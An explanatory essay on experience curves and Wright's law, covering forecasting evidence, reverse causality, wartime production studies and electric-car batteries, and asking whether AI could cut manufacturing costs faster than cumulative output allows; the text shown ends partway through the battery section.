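# Can AI lower manufacturing costs faster than experience curves allow?

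## What an experience curve measures and what beating it would mean

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to the total number of units ever made, which economists call cumulative output, or simply experience. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Solar panels are the standard example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell by 20% with each doubling of worldwide capacity, from $106 to $0.38 per watt in about four decades. The same article lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as products that have not followed the pattern. Engineers also apply the curve to products that barely exist, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does in its cost projections for the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

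Whether AI can lower manufacturing costs faster depends on why those costs fall. AI systems can supply far more engineering thought than a company could ever hire, and they don't need a factory to do it. If products get cheaper because people think hard about how to make them, much more thinking should lower costs sooner. But if products get cheaper because factories keep making them and the people inside keep finding out what goes wrong, someone still has to make the units, and AI helps only if it speeds up production or increases what they learn from each unit.

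### Wright's aircraft and the formula

The curve goes back to T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922 and published his results in 1936. Labour per airframe was roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number built, so the eighth airframe needed about half the labour of the first. His samples were small, with one covering fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40, as Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*.

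Written as a formula, the relation is

cost = A × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative output, A is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent, which sets how strongly cost responds to output. Doubling Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever Z was beforehand. Cost therefore falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b) at every doubling, and that percentage is the learning rate. Wright's cube root means b = 1/3, or a learning rate of about 20%. Some authors quote the cost that remains after a doubling instead, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the progress ratio, so an "80% curve" in the older aircraft literature is a learning rate of 20%. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the plain version: the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second.

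A product that costs $100 today and has a learning rate of 20%, which makes b about 0.32, would cost $80 after one doubling of cumulative output, $64 after two and about $51 after three. Three doublings require producers to make seven more units for every unit they had made at the start.

The formula contains no dates, so a yearly figure requires an assumption about how fast output grows. If cumulative output doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 11% a year, and the product reaches $51 after six years. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) told its clients in early papers that when cumulative output grows at a constant yearly rate, cost falls by about the same percentage each year. The general form of Moore's law is the hypothesis that cost falls by a fixed percentage a year regardless of how much anyone produces. When output grows smoothly, this is very hard to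 tell apart from an experience curve.

### Hours, costs and prices

The vertical axis of an experience curve often shows something other than cost. Wright's best-known result concerned direct labour hours, and *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) notes that it used the cumulative average, meaning the mean labour per aeroplane over all the aeroplanes built so far. Many later accounts state the law for the latest unit instead. Over a long run, the two versions have the same exponent but different levels. With b = 0.32, the latest unit takes about 68% of the run's average labour per unit, so confusing the two curves gives a wrong estimate of the next unit's cost.

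The choice between measuring hours and measuring money matters more. Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. The first five production aircraft, delivered in September 1941, took 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of almost 90%. The price the government paid fell only about 40% over the programme, from $242,200 to $144,824. Materials dominate the total cost of an aeroplane, and workers' growing skill does little to lower the price of aluminium. A learning rate estimated from labour hours can therefore badly overstate how fast the whole product gets cheaper. Prices also include the seller's margin, so a price war can push a price curve down even if nothing changes in the factory.

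Colasuonno reports that Wright changed the slope of his total cost curve at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so it was not one straight line on logarithmic paper. Wright presumably extrapolated the later changes, since he had data for few aeroplanes. He also found that material and overhead costs fell with quantity, but the claim that every cost falls at one steady rate came later. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, traces that claim to BCG, which told its clients in 1968 that all costs fell by 20–30% per doubling, without limit.

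An experience curve also depends on whose output is counted. Wright's law began as a statement about one model of aeroplane in one plant. As *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes, researchers have since fitted it to everything from single plants to the entire world's output of a product. A single plant's curve can be thought of as workers and engineers getting better at a task, but a worldwide curve also includes new factories, rival firms copying one another and suppliers improving their parts. A new plant can double its own cumulative output much more easily than an industry can double the world's, so a learning rate measured at one level can't safely be used to forecast costs at the other.

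### Why cost might fall

One explanation for the experience curve is learning by doing, in which cost falls because people get better at making a product as they make more of it. Cost may also fall with calendar time, as materials, computers and methods improve elsewhere in the economy, even if the product's own makers learn nothing. Cost reductions that come from research and development are called learning by searching. Economies of scale lower cost because a plant that makes more per month can divide the work more finely and spread its fixed expenses, regardless of how much it made in the past. New capital may also lower cost, as better machines replace labour. BCG promoted the curve, but its *The Experience Curve* supports this last explanation. It reports that costs do not decline as expected when companies hold back investment by demanding high returns, and it acknowledges that the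 basic mechanism still lacks an adequate explanation.

Wright's account mixes several of these. He listed the growing proficiency of workers, fewer changes to disrupt their work, the spreading of set-up time over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina observes that the list matches, almost point for point, Adam Smith's reasons why a pin factory with divided labour outproduces lone pin makers, though Smith was writing about scale. Thompson considers only one of Wright's explanations to be clearly organisational learning. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) raises the possibility that cumulative output instead indicates how much profit there is to make, and that the profit draws in the effort that lowers cost.

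Learning by doing entered economic theory in 1962 with Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Growth economists had recently shown that the accumulation of machines alone could not account for rising incomes. They attributed the rest to technical progress, which they modelled as something that arrived with time. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave governments nothing to act on. Arrow proposed experience as the cause of technical progress. His evidence included Wright's airframes and the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years with no new investment, so new machines could not explain the gain.

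Arrow did not think repetition was enough, however. He concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems. This seems to me the most important qualification for the AI question. If the thousandth unit helps only because it reveals a problem nobody had seen, an AI system that could find that problem in a simulation would not need the thousandth unit. But if the problem shows up only in real production, the AI system has to wait for production too.

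### Four ways of going faster

A forecast that AI will cut the cost of the $100 product much faster than 11% a year could mean any of four things.

Producers might build sooner. If cumulative output doubles every year instead of every two years, cost falls 20% a year and the product reaches $51 after three years instead of six. Wright's law still holds, because the cost at each level of cumulative output is the same. But for cumulative output to double within a year, factories must make as many units in that year as all producers made in all previous years combined, and customers must want them. AI might speed up plant design or construction, but producers would still have to make the units.

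The other possibilities all change the curve. A level shift is a one-time cut in cost, after which the curve keeps its old slope. Say an AI system finds a better layout for the production line and cuts the product's cost at once by 20%, from $100 to $80. Each later doubling still removes 20%, so the product costs $41 after three doublings. The gain stays fixed at one doubling, or two years at the example's pace. Cost falls by 28% in the year of the change and by 11% again the year after, so a forecast that extended the first year's rate would greatly overstate later savings. Sustaining the faster rate would take similar discoveries every year.

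Learning more from each unit also lowers the level of the curve without changing its slope. If producers learned twice as much from every unit, they would have the experience of 2Z units after making Z, and cost would be A × (2Z)^(−b), which is 20% below the old curve at every point. If the better learning starts only today, cost moves gradually towards the lower curve, and the product costs about $42 after three doublings.

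A steeper slope is a lasting rise in the experience exponent b, so that every later doubling of output cuts cost by a larger percentage. If the learning rate rises from 20% to 30%, b rises from 0.32 to 0.51. The product then costs $34 after three doublings instead of $51, and about $3 after ten doublings instead of $11. If output doubles every two years, cost falls by about 16% a year. This is a far stronger claim than a level shift, because each doubling has to cut cost as much as a tripling did before, so AI's contribution must keep growing as experience accumulates.

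Finally, AI might lower the cost floor, the least that a unit can cost with a given technology, which depends mainly on materials, energy and the physics of the process. The plain formula has no floor, so cost falls towards zero, but real products contain materials such as steel or silicon that manufacturers have to buy. If $40 of the $100 is a floor and only the other $60 follows the 20% curve, the product costs $71 after three doublings and still costs $46 after ten. A new process that halved the floor to $20, with the remaining $80 on the curve, would bring those costs down to $61 and $29. Early researchers disagreed about whether aircraft costs had reached anything like a floor. Colasuonno cites a Boeing study that found the curve flattening after a large number of units, and work by the economist Armen Alchian, who found no end to the decline in his data but could not rule one out at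 larger outputs.

These changes can also work against each other. The same Boeing study argued that intense planning and tooling before production reduce the labour in the first unit but also flatten the slope, because less remains to improve. If careful preparation brings the first unit down from $100 to $70 but cuts the learning rate from 20% to 10%, both versions cost about $51 after three doublings, and the less prepared one is cheaper from then on. An AI system that did most of a factory's improving in advance could likewise make the first units much cheaper but slow the later decline in costs. It would stay ahead only if it also found improvements that the factory would never have found on its own.

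## Why cumulative output and calendar time are hard to separate

The $100 product of the last section became about 11% cheaper every year while its cumulative output doubled every two years. Plotting its cost against cumulative output gives a learning rate of 20%, but a steady yearly decline fits the data just as well. Building faster would cut costs faster only if output caused the decline. Most real products have very similar records.

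### Sahal's identity

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that two smooth trends are enough to produce an experience curve, whatever makes the product cheaper. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate m and that cumulative output Z grows exponentially at rate g:

cost = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Z = Z₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives the date in terms of cumulative output, t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Substituting that date into the first equation removes time altogether:

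cost = C₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's formula with b = m/g, and the derivation never assumes that output affects cost. For the $100 product, m is about 0.112 and g is about 0.347, so b is about 0.32, which corresponds to a 20% learning rate.

The exponent is the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative output grows, so a product can have a high learning rate simply because its output grows slowly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses cost and output data for 51 products, including beer and the white pigment titanium dioxide. Both became about 3.6% cheaper each year. Cumulative output grew by roughly 15% a year for beer and only 3% for the pigment, which gives exponents of 0.24 and 1.19. Those exponents mean learning rates of 15% for beer and 56% for the pigment, even though their costs fell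 at about the same rate each year.

Lafond and colleagues track milk by a measure of performance instead of cost, and estimate an exponent of 2.6, or an 83% improvement per doubling of cumulative output. They attribute such high figures partly to their correction for output made before the records begin. They assume that earlier output grew at the recorded rate, which gives a slow-growing product a very large stock of past output, so each further doubling takes a very long time.

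Booms and slumps in production usually do little to separate cumulative output from time, because one year's output is a small part of the total. In an industry that has long grown by 10% a year, past output adds up to about ten years of current output, so a year of production 20% below trend leaves the total less than 2% below where it would have been. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of yearly growth in cumulative output is roughly the variance of yearly growth in output multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of output. At 10% growth, the standard deviation for cumulative output is therefore about 22% of that for output. In their records for primary aluminium, yearly growth in output varied by about 26 percentage points and yearly growth in cumulative output by 4.

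### Forecasting contests

If the two laws fit the past equally well, one may still forecast better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy and hardware, each with 10 to 39 years of yearly data. For every possible past date, they fitted a formula to the data up to then, forecast the later costs and measured the error.

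The comparison covered six formulas for predicting cost. The general form of Moore's law used only the date. Wright's law used only cumulative output, and a variant of it lagged cumulative output by a year. Goddard's formula used current yearly output, on the theory that costs fall only through economies of scale. A formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined cumulative and yearly output, and one by Nordhaus combined cumulative output with the date.

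Nordhaus's combined model would be the most useful one here if it predicted well, since it assigns part of the cost decline to output and part to time. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and dropped it from the comparison. When output and time move together, a regression can give one of them far too much weight and offset the excess with the other. The error shows up only when the relationship between the two changes slightly.

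The remaining five formulas performed similarly. Wright's gave the best forecasts, but Moore's came close, and the difference between them at long horizons fell just short of statistical significance. Goddard's did worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair combination at long ones. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so Wright's small advantage is weak evidence about why costs fall.

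Nagy and colleagues interpret the poor short-horizon forecasts from Goddard's formula, which uses yearly output, as evidence of a learning effect on top of economies of scale, because cumulative output evidently contains information that yearly output lacks. That inference seems premature. Cumulative output is much smoother than yearly output, so it also tracks calendar time more closely, and Goddard's formula also did worse at short horizons than a formula based on calendar time alone.

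They also checked Sahal's identity directly. In almost every case cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted exponents were close to m/g, as the identity predicts. They acknowledge that their data therefore cannot distinguish between the two laws, because the database had too few products whose output did not grow exponentially. They suspected that Moore's law would fall further behind Wright's law over longer periods, since other work had found information technologies improving faster than exponentially.

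Lafond and colleagues took the contest further by working out how large the errors ought to be. A learning rate usually yields a single line into the future, with no indication of how far off it may be. They instead related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative output, plus a random shock that stays in the cost for good. For a forecast τ years ahead, made from n past yearly changes, the expected squared error under Moore's law is

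K² × (τ + τ²/n)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shock. The first term covers future shocks piling up. The second covers the error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year of extrapolation. Under Wright's law the second term becomes the square of total future growth in cumulative output, divided by the sum of the squared past yearly growth rates. If cumulative output always grows at the same rate r, that is (τr)² / (nr²), which is τ²/n again. The two laws then have the same error formula as well as the same central forecast. Wright's law gains an advantage only when the growth of cumulative output has varied enough in the past to pin down the exponent.

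A test on the 51 products used six years of data at a time to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's, and their errors were usually similar in size and direction. The test gave Wright's law an advantage, because its forecasts used the actual future output, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

For solar panels, with 41 years of data, the two laws gave nearly identical yearly declines in the logarithm of cost, 0.1209 and 0.1213. The uncertainty around either is large. With the solar figures, the approximate formula gives a ten-year forecast a 95% range from about a third to about three times the central estimate.

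Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth (2008) found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend, while Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The choice of products also matters. Lafond and colleagues took their records from published experience curves, many of them for chemicals, and kept only products that had improved significantly and whose output had grown. This selection leaves out most of the products that might have made it possible to distinguish the effect of experience from that of time.

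### Cheaper goods sell more

Cumulative output and calendar time move together. Lower costs also directly raise output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Economists call this reverse causality.

*How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes an imaginary solar industry that has made 0.4 megawatts of panels by 1976. Its costs fall 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production. Every 20% price cut doubles demand, so the industry sells 0.4 megawatts over the next two years, then 0.8, then 1.6. Cumulative output therefore doubles every two years, from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.6. A chart of this industry would show a perfect 20% learning rate, even though producing more panels did not lower costs. If a government subsidised more panels, output would rise but costs would not fall any faster.

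The 2020 study of wartime production by Lafond and colleagues describes simulations that Thompson ran in 2012. Cost in the simulated data depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, while buyers responded to price. Regressions on these data showed an effect of experience even though there was none. Thompson regards the link between unit cost and cumulative output as one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but finds too little direct evidence that it reflects organisations learning.

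Real industries probably have some learning and some outside progress. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what an experience curve measures in that case. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, was worried about climate models that had adopted learning rates as their account of technical progress. The model needs four quantities:

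- b, the true experience exponent;
- h, the yearly rate of cost decline from everything else, including research, economies of scale and inventions made in other industries;
- z, the yearly growth in demand that would occur at a constant price, as population and incomes rise;
- ε, the price elasticity, meaning the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1%.

Output grows at a steady rate g, so cumulative output also grows at g. Prices follow costs. The yearly decline in price, p, is then

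p = h + b × g

and the yearly growth in output is

g = z + ε × p

Each equation contains the other's result, because cheaper goods sell more and greater sales bring more learning. Solving the two together gives

p = (h + bz) / (1 − εb)

g = (z + εh) / (1 − εb)

By Sahal's identity, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative output finds the exponent p/g, and the shared denominator cancels:

fitted exponent = (h + bz) / (z + εh)

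The fitted exponent equals b only when h is zero. In the newsletter's industry, b and z are both zero, so the formula reduces to 1/ε. The curve there measures how strongly customers respond to price, not anything about the factory.

Nordhaus uses ordinary values, with a demand elasticity of 1, demand growth of 4% a year and outside progress of 1% a year. If there is no learning, the fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, the fitted one is (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04)/0.05 = 0.4. Even this modest outside progress would lead a researcher to report a learning rate of 24% when the true one is 16%.

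The direction of the error follows from subtracting b from the fitted exponent:

error = h × (1 − εb) / (z + εh)

With positive outside progress, the curve overstates learning whenever εb is below 1. The working paper gives this inequality backwards, as "εb > 1", and Nordhaus repeats the mistake in a 2011 summary for a National Academies workshop. The accompanying remark that the bias is upward for elasticities below 4 is consistent only with εb below 1, since an exponent of 0.25 times an elasticity of 4 is 1. The model also has a steady state only if εb is below 1. Otherwise each price cut would increase sales, and therefore learning, enough to cause another price cut at least as large, and costs would collapse.

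In this simple model the curve overstates learning, but that need not hold for every product. If materials get steadily more expensive, h can be negative, and the curve then understates learning. *Bending the learning curve* re-estimates the curves for wind turbines and solar panels with a method designed to withstand reverse causality, and concludes that the learning rate for solar should be revised upward.

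### Putting output and time in one regression

When cumulative output grows smoothly, a regression that includes both cumulative output and the date cannot separate their effects on cost. The yearly decline in cost is m = bg + h, where b is the experience exponent, g is the growth rate of cumulative output, and h is the yearly decline due to outside progress. The records give only m and g, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. For the $100 product, b = 0.32 with no outside progress fits perfectly, but so does b = 0.16 with outside progress of 5.6% a year, or b = 0 with 11.2%. Even b = 0.5 fits if outside forces push costs up by about 6% a year.

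Statisticians call this collinearity. Real data fluctuate a little, so a regression will always produce one of these combinations, but which one depends on those fluctuations. Collinearity makes the estimates very imprecise, though it doesn't bias them, and they can change a lot when a researcher changes some detail of the method. The wartime study by Lafond and colleagues collects examples from other work. Papineau found that adding a time trend to data on renewable energy technologies sharply reduced the apparent effect of experience. In a study of defects at a car plant, Levitt, List and Syverson got opposite signs for time and experience from weekly data, but the problem disappeared with the larger set of daily data.

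Nordhaus regressed US non-farm business productivity from 1948 to 2007 on time and cumulative output, first separately and then together. Productivity was measured as output per combined unit of labour and capital. For cumulative output, Nordhaus used government figures from 1929 and extended them back to 1800 at an assumed 3.9% a year. With time alone in the regression, productivity grew 1.05% a year. With cumulative output alone, the exponent was 0.278, which implies a plausible 18% cost cut per doubling of cumulative output. With both, the exponent rose to 2.15, which implies a 77% cut per doubling. Since productivity grew only about 1% a year, the regression must have offset this with a time trend of around −7% a year. The quoted margin of error on the 2.15 was only 0.27, so the implausible estimate looked precise. The workshop summary reports that the errors of the cumulative-output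 regression were strongly correlated from one year to the next, at 0.89, so sixty years of such data contain much less independent evidence than sixty observations would suggest.

Nordhaus then repeated the exercise for 34 industries, comparing the price of each industry's output with average hourly earnings. Without a time trend, only 4 of the 34 exponents fell between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considers plausible. The median was 1.16 and the largest was 10.1. When a time trend was added, the new exponents were almost uncorrelated with the old ones, with a correlation of 0.009.

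A fair objection is that these industries are very broad and include restaurants, retail trade and securities dealing, for which nobody would draw an experience curve. Nordhaus defends the choice because the price and output figures are unusually good. The test doesn't measure how quickly a battery plant learns, but it does show that regressions on smoothly growing data are an unreliable way to find out. Most experience curves for narrower products are fitted to shorter records of similarly smooth growth.

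A mistaken exponent can lead planners to underestimate production costs. If making a unit today lowers the cost of every later unit, a planner should subtract those savings from today's cost, so a product with a high learning rate will look cheap. Nordhaus calculates that a planner who uses an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5% will underestimate the full cost of an extra unit by 39% to 51% if costs are falling because of progress that doesn't depend on output. The fusion projections in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* are vulnerable to this error because cumulative units are the only thing that lowers cost in their learning formula, though the standard does treat the learning rate as uncertain.

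### Why a good forecast is not enough

The forecasting contests show that either law predicts costs fairly well as long as an industry carries on as before, but AI matters for costs only if the industry departs from that pattern. Three readings of the $100 product fit its history equally well. They give the same forecast if output keeps growing at the old pace, but different forecasts if that pace changes.

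| Reading of the past | Cost after three years, old pace | If cumulative output doubles every year | If it doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output caused all of the decline | $72 | $51 | $85 |
| Output caused half | $72 | $61 | $78 |
| Output caused none | $72 | $72 | $72 |

A perfect forecasting record in the first column gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Nagy and colleagues use solar power as an example. If growth in panel production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative output is well established but the causal relationship is not.

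Nordhaus's h is a residual that combines research inside the industry, ideas from other industries and economies of scale. Arrow's complaint about time trends applies fully to h, because it can be estimated without being explained. AI might greatly increase the research part and leave the rest unchanged, and estimating the size of that part requires evidence about research itself.

Suppose AI raised outside progress in Nordhaus's second example from 1% to 3% a year and left the true exponent at 0.25. Once growth settled at its new rate, cost would fall 5.3% a year instead of 2.7%, partly because lower prices would increase sales and the extra output would bring more learning. The fitted exponent would rise from 0.40 to 0.57, so the apparent learning rate would go from 24% to 33%. Observers might well conclude that factories had started to learn more from each unit, even though each doubling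 of output in itself still cut costs by 16%.

To separate the rows of the table, researchers need cases where output sped up or slowed down for reasons unrelated to cost. Such cases are rare in ordinary markets, so some researchers have studied munitions orders from the Second World War. *Learning by Doing* (Thompson, 2010) gives a more general reason to doubt the top row. It reviews the studies available by then and concludes that long periods of rising productivity generally involve something besides passive learning, which is learning that comes as a free by-product of making things.

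## Estimates from wartime orders and subsidised demand

In Nordhaus's model, experience curves are misleading because lower prices increase sales. If buyers ignored price, the price elasticity ε would be zero and output would grow only for reasons unrelated to cost. Cost would then fall each year by h + b × g, and a researcher could work out both h and b by comparing periods of faster and slower growth.

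Suppose an army buys a product heavily one month and lightly the next. In the heavy month, cumulative output grows by 20% and unit cost falls by 6%. In the light month, output grows by 5% and cost falls by 3%. The extra 15 points of growth came with 3 extra points of cost reduction, so the learning exponent b is 3/15, or 0.2. Learning accounts for 1 point of the light month's decline (0.2 × 5%), and the other 2 points would have happened whatever the army ordered.

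Governments have occasionally changed demand this sharply, for reasons unconnected with cost, by fighting wars and by subsidising some products more than others.

### Munitions in the Second World War

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the officials placing orders soon cared much less about price. In 1940 they awarded contracts on twelve criteria, including price. By March 1942 they used three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Lafond and colleagues use this history to argue that wartime demand was largely independent of cost. Orders also surged, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output was less closely correlated with time than usual.

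Lafond and colleagues open with Ford's M-20 armoured car. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943, dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. They take this as evidence that past output matters more than current output. The pattern counts against economies of scale, but a time trend would also make hours fall steadily regardless of output, so this example alone can't establish that experience was responsible.

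They therefore assembled three much larger sets of records:

- **Labour hours.** Monthly hours per unit for 152 products or plants, of which 124 are aircraft, 5 are ships and 23 are Ford products, mostly motor vehicles.
- **Munitions costs.** An early and a late unit cost for 523 products of every kind, paired with monthly output. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
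- **Contract prices.** Monthly price indices for branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945.

Their preferred regression relates changes in cost to changes in cumulative output:

Δ ln(cost) = −h − b × Δ ln(Z) + error

Here Δ means the change from one month to the next, and h is now a monthly rate. The regression applies the method from the army example to thousands of months at once. For the munitions costs, where each product has only two dates, it compares products whose output grew quickly with those whose output grew slowly.

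| Wartime data | Monthly fall in cost | Monthly growth in cumulative output | Exponent b | Monthly time trend h | Trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Munitions costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 0.4% | 54% |

The exponents correspond to learning rates of about 14%, 4% and 7%. Once the regression included experience and time, current monthly output had almost no effect on cost, so there is little evidence of economies of scale in these data.

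These figures come from the 2020 working paper. In the 2022 *Journal of Economic History* version, Lafond and colleagues again conclude that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The article's *Online Appendix* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) gives the same 0.217 exponent and one-third share for labour hours.

"Roughly similar proportions" describes the war, not manufacturing in general. The trend's share depends on how fast output grew, because learning contributes b × g, the experience exponent times the growth rate of cumulative output. Munitions makers doubled their cumulative output about every nine months. If it had grown by 10% a year, with the same exponent and trend, learning would have lowered costs by about half a percent a year and the trend by nearly 5%, making the trend's share about 90%. Because the shares vary with output growth, the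 exponents are more useful for forecasting.

The labour-hours estimate is the most precise of the three exponents, but hours fall faster than the cost of a whole product, and the estimate depends on the method. When Lafond and colleagues fitted monthly changes in cost and output, they got a learning rate of 14% and a trend of about 23% a year. Fitting levels to the same records gave a learning rate of 19% and a trend of only about 5% a year. They prefer changes because the errors in the levels regression persist from month to month, and Thompson's simulations produced spurious learning under that condition. Lafond and colleagues also report that relating this month's hours to last month's cumulative output halves the exponent to 0.109, although using last month's figure as an instrument leaves it near 0.22.

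The contract-price estimate is weaker. It rests on seven series, after Lafond and colleagues dropped the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods and whose prices rose. If each series has its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience disappears, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out the original 0.106. Output was also only partly separated from time. The correlation between them was 0.81 for labour hours, 0.86 for contract prices and 0.59 for munitions costs, so the munitions data are the best of the three for telling their effects apart.

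Another weakness is that nobody recorded how many units of each product Americans had made by 1940, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it by category. They put it at about a fifth of wartime output for aircraft and about twice wartime output for trucks. They tried many other values and concluded that the trend's share could not plausibly exceed about 70%.

### What the time trend contains

The wartime trend, like Nordhaus's h, is a residual, so it could include better machine tools, methods borrowed from other industries, or research by government laboratories.

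Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for individual products, so they can't say how much of the trend was due to research. Federal research grew very fast during the war. If it lowered unit costs, some of its effect is in the trend and some is probably in the exponent, because research spending and output rose together. Both estimates would then be too high. But military research often aimed at better weapons, which can raise unit costs.

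The exponent is also ambiguous in this way, because it measures the effect of anything that grew along with a product's own output, including new equipment or process research that a large order made worthwhile. That is enough for a government deciding whether to place an order, but it doesn't show whether the savings came from production itself or from working out better methods.

War production was unusual in ways that could bias the estimates in either direction. Factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas many modern products change every year or two. The government also reimbursed or renegotiated many contractors' costs, so firms had limited hope of keeping any savings. Firms in a competitive industry might work harder at learning.

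### Which plants got the orders

The war determined how many aircraft the United States wanted, but officials chose who would build them and naturally preferred plants that could deliver. This is a serious problem for plant-level learning curves. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) addresses it with wartime records from aircraft plants. The discussion paper of the same title (Ilzetzki 2023) shows that the production lines with the most cumulative output had already been more productive than the others for a year beforehand. Some of the apparent effect of experience on productivity therefore arises because more productive plants received more orders.

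Most series in Lafond and colleagues' labour-hours data are for aircraft plants, so the objection applies to them. Using monthly changes removes any permanent gap between good and bad plants, but it doesn't help if officials moved orders towards plants that were improving faster. Lafond and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker for single firms than for whole categories of equipment.

Ilzetzki's solution is an instrument based on military strategy. The records cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and Ilzetzki groups the models into six broad types, including bombers, fighters, transports and trainers. Ilzetzki predicts demand on a production line in a given month from the output of every other line in the country that made the same type. Officials might have preferred one bomber plant to another because it was efficient, but they chose between bombers and fighters on military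 grounds. In August 1943, for instance, the air force lost 60 of the 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt because the targets lay beyond the range of fighter escorts. It then insisted on escorts, a decision unrelated to how cheaply any plant could build fighters.

A 1% rise in orders raised a line's output per worker-hour by about a third of a percent within twelve months, relative to other lines. Ilzetzki found a similar gain in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). He measured capital by each plant's floor space and adjusted for the number of shifts, so the gain isn't just the result of more machinery or longer hours.

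The one-third looks like Wright's cube root, but it describes the response to current orders, while Wright's number describes the response to all the aircraft a plant had ever built. Ilzetzki tried to separate the two effects and largely could not, since a plant that gets more orders also builds up more experience. After allowing for current output, the effect of cumulative output faded very quickly. Ilzetzki doesn't conclude that learning by doing was absent, because plants that learned and then soon forgot would give the same result. But the finding makes it harder to justify using the one-third as an experience exponent.

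The gains were concentrated in plants that were short of capacity. Ilzetzki divided plants by how heavily they used their buildings and equipment early in the war. After the same increase in orders, the busier half gained about 60% more in labour productivity than the less busy half and about twice as much in total factor productivity. Dividing the plants by weekly hours per worker or by local labour shortages gave similar results. The busier plants were older, but controlling for age made the difference slightly larger.

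A plant with spare machines and workers can use them to meet a big order, but one already running long shifts has to find a better method. Ilzetzki found that these busier plants were more likely to adopt line production, sent more work to subcontractors and were better at limiting absenteeism. Managers had to look for these improvements, which did not come automatically with output.

If the gains were limited by the effort of finding better methods, and managers made that effort only under pressure, then AI systems that greatly reduced the effort needed might bring similar gains to plants under no pressure.

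The most prominent improvement in these factories, however, was line production, which depended on high volume. Car makers had used it for decades, so the aircraft industry did not have to invent it. Ilzetzki quotes a post-war study by Lilley and colleagues, who explained that aircraft makers had avoided these methods "because of their high cost at peacetime volumes of output". Extra engineering work would not have made an assembly line profitable at a few aircraft a month unless it had also made the line much cheaper to build.

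### Electric-car batteries

Subsidies let researchers apply the same idea to a modern product. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies the batteries in electric cars sold between 2013 and 2020 in thirteen countries that accounted for over 95% of world sales. Battery costs fell by almost 90% in the decade to 2020, and industry experts credited much of this to learning by doing. Engineers must tune hundreds of settings to make battery cells, and tiny impurities ruin the product. Tesla and Panasonic's Nevada factory scrapped 80–90% of its output when it opened in 2017, and took years to get that down to 15%.

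Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from car prices. A car's price is the sum of the battery's cost, the cost of the rest of the car, and the markups of the battery maker and the car maker. The researchers estimated the car maker's markup from how strongly buyers respond to price, the battery maker's markup from a model of bargaining between the two companies, and the non-battery cost from the car's size, power and other features. Subtracting these from the price leaves the battery's cost. The result depends on each of these estimates, but it matches industry reports of battery prices reasonably well.

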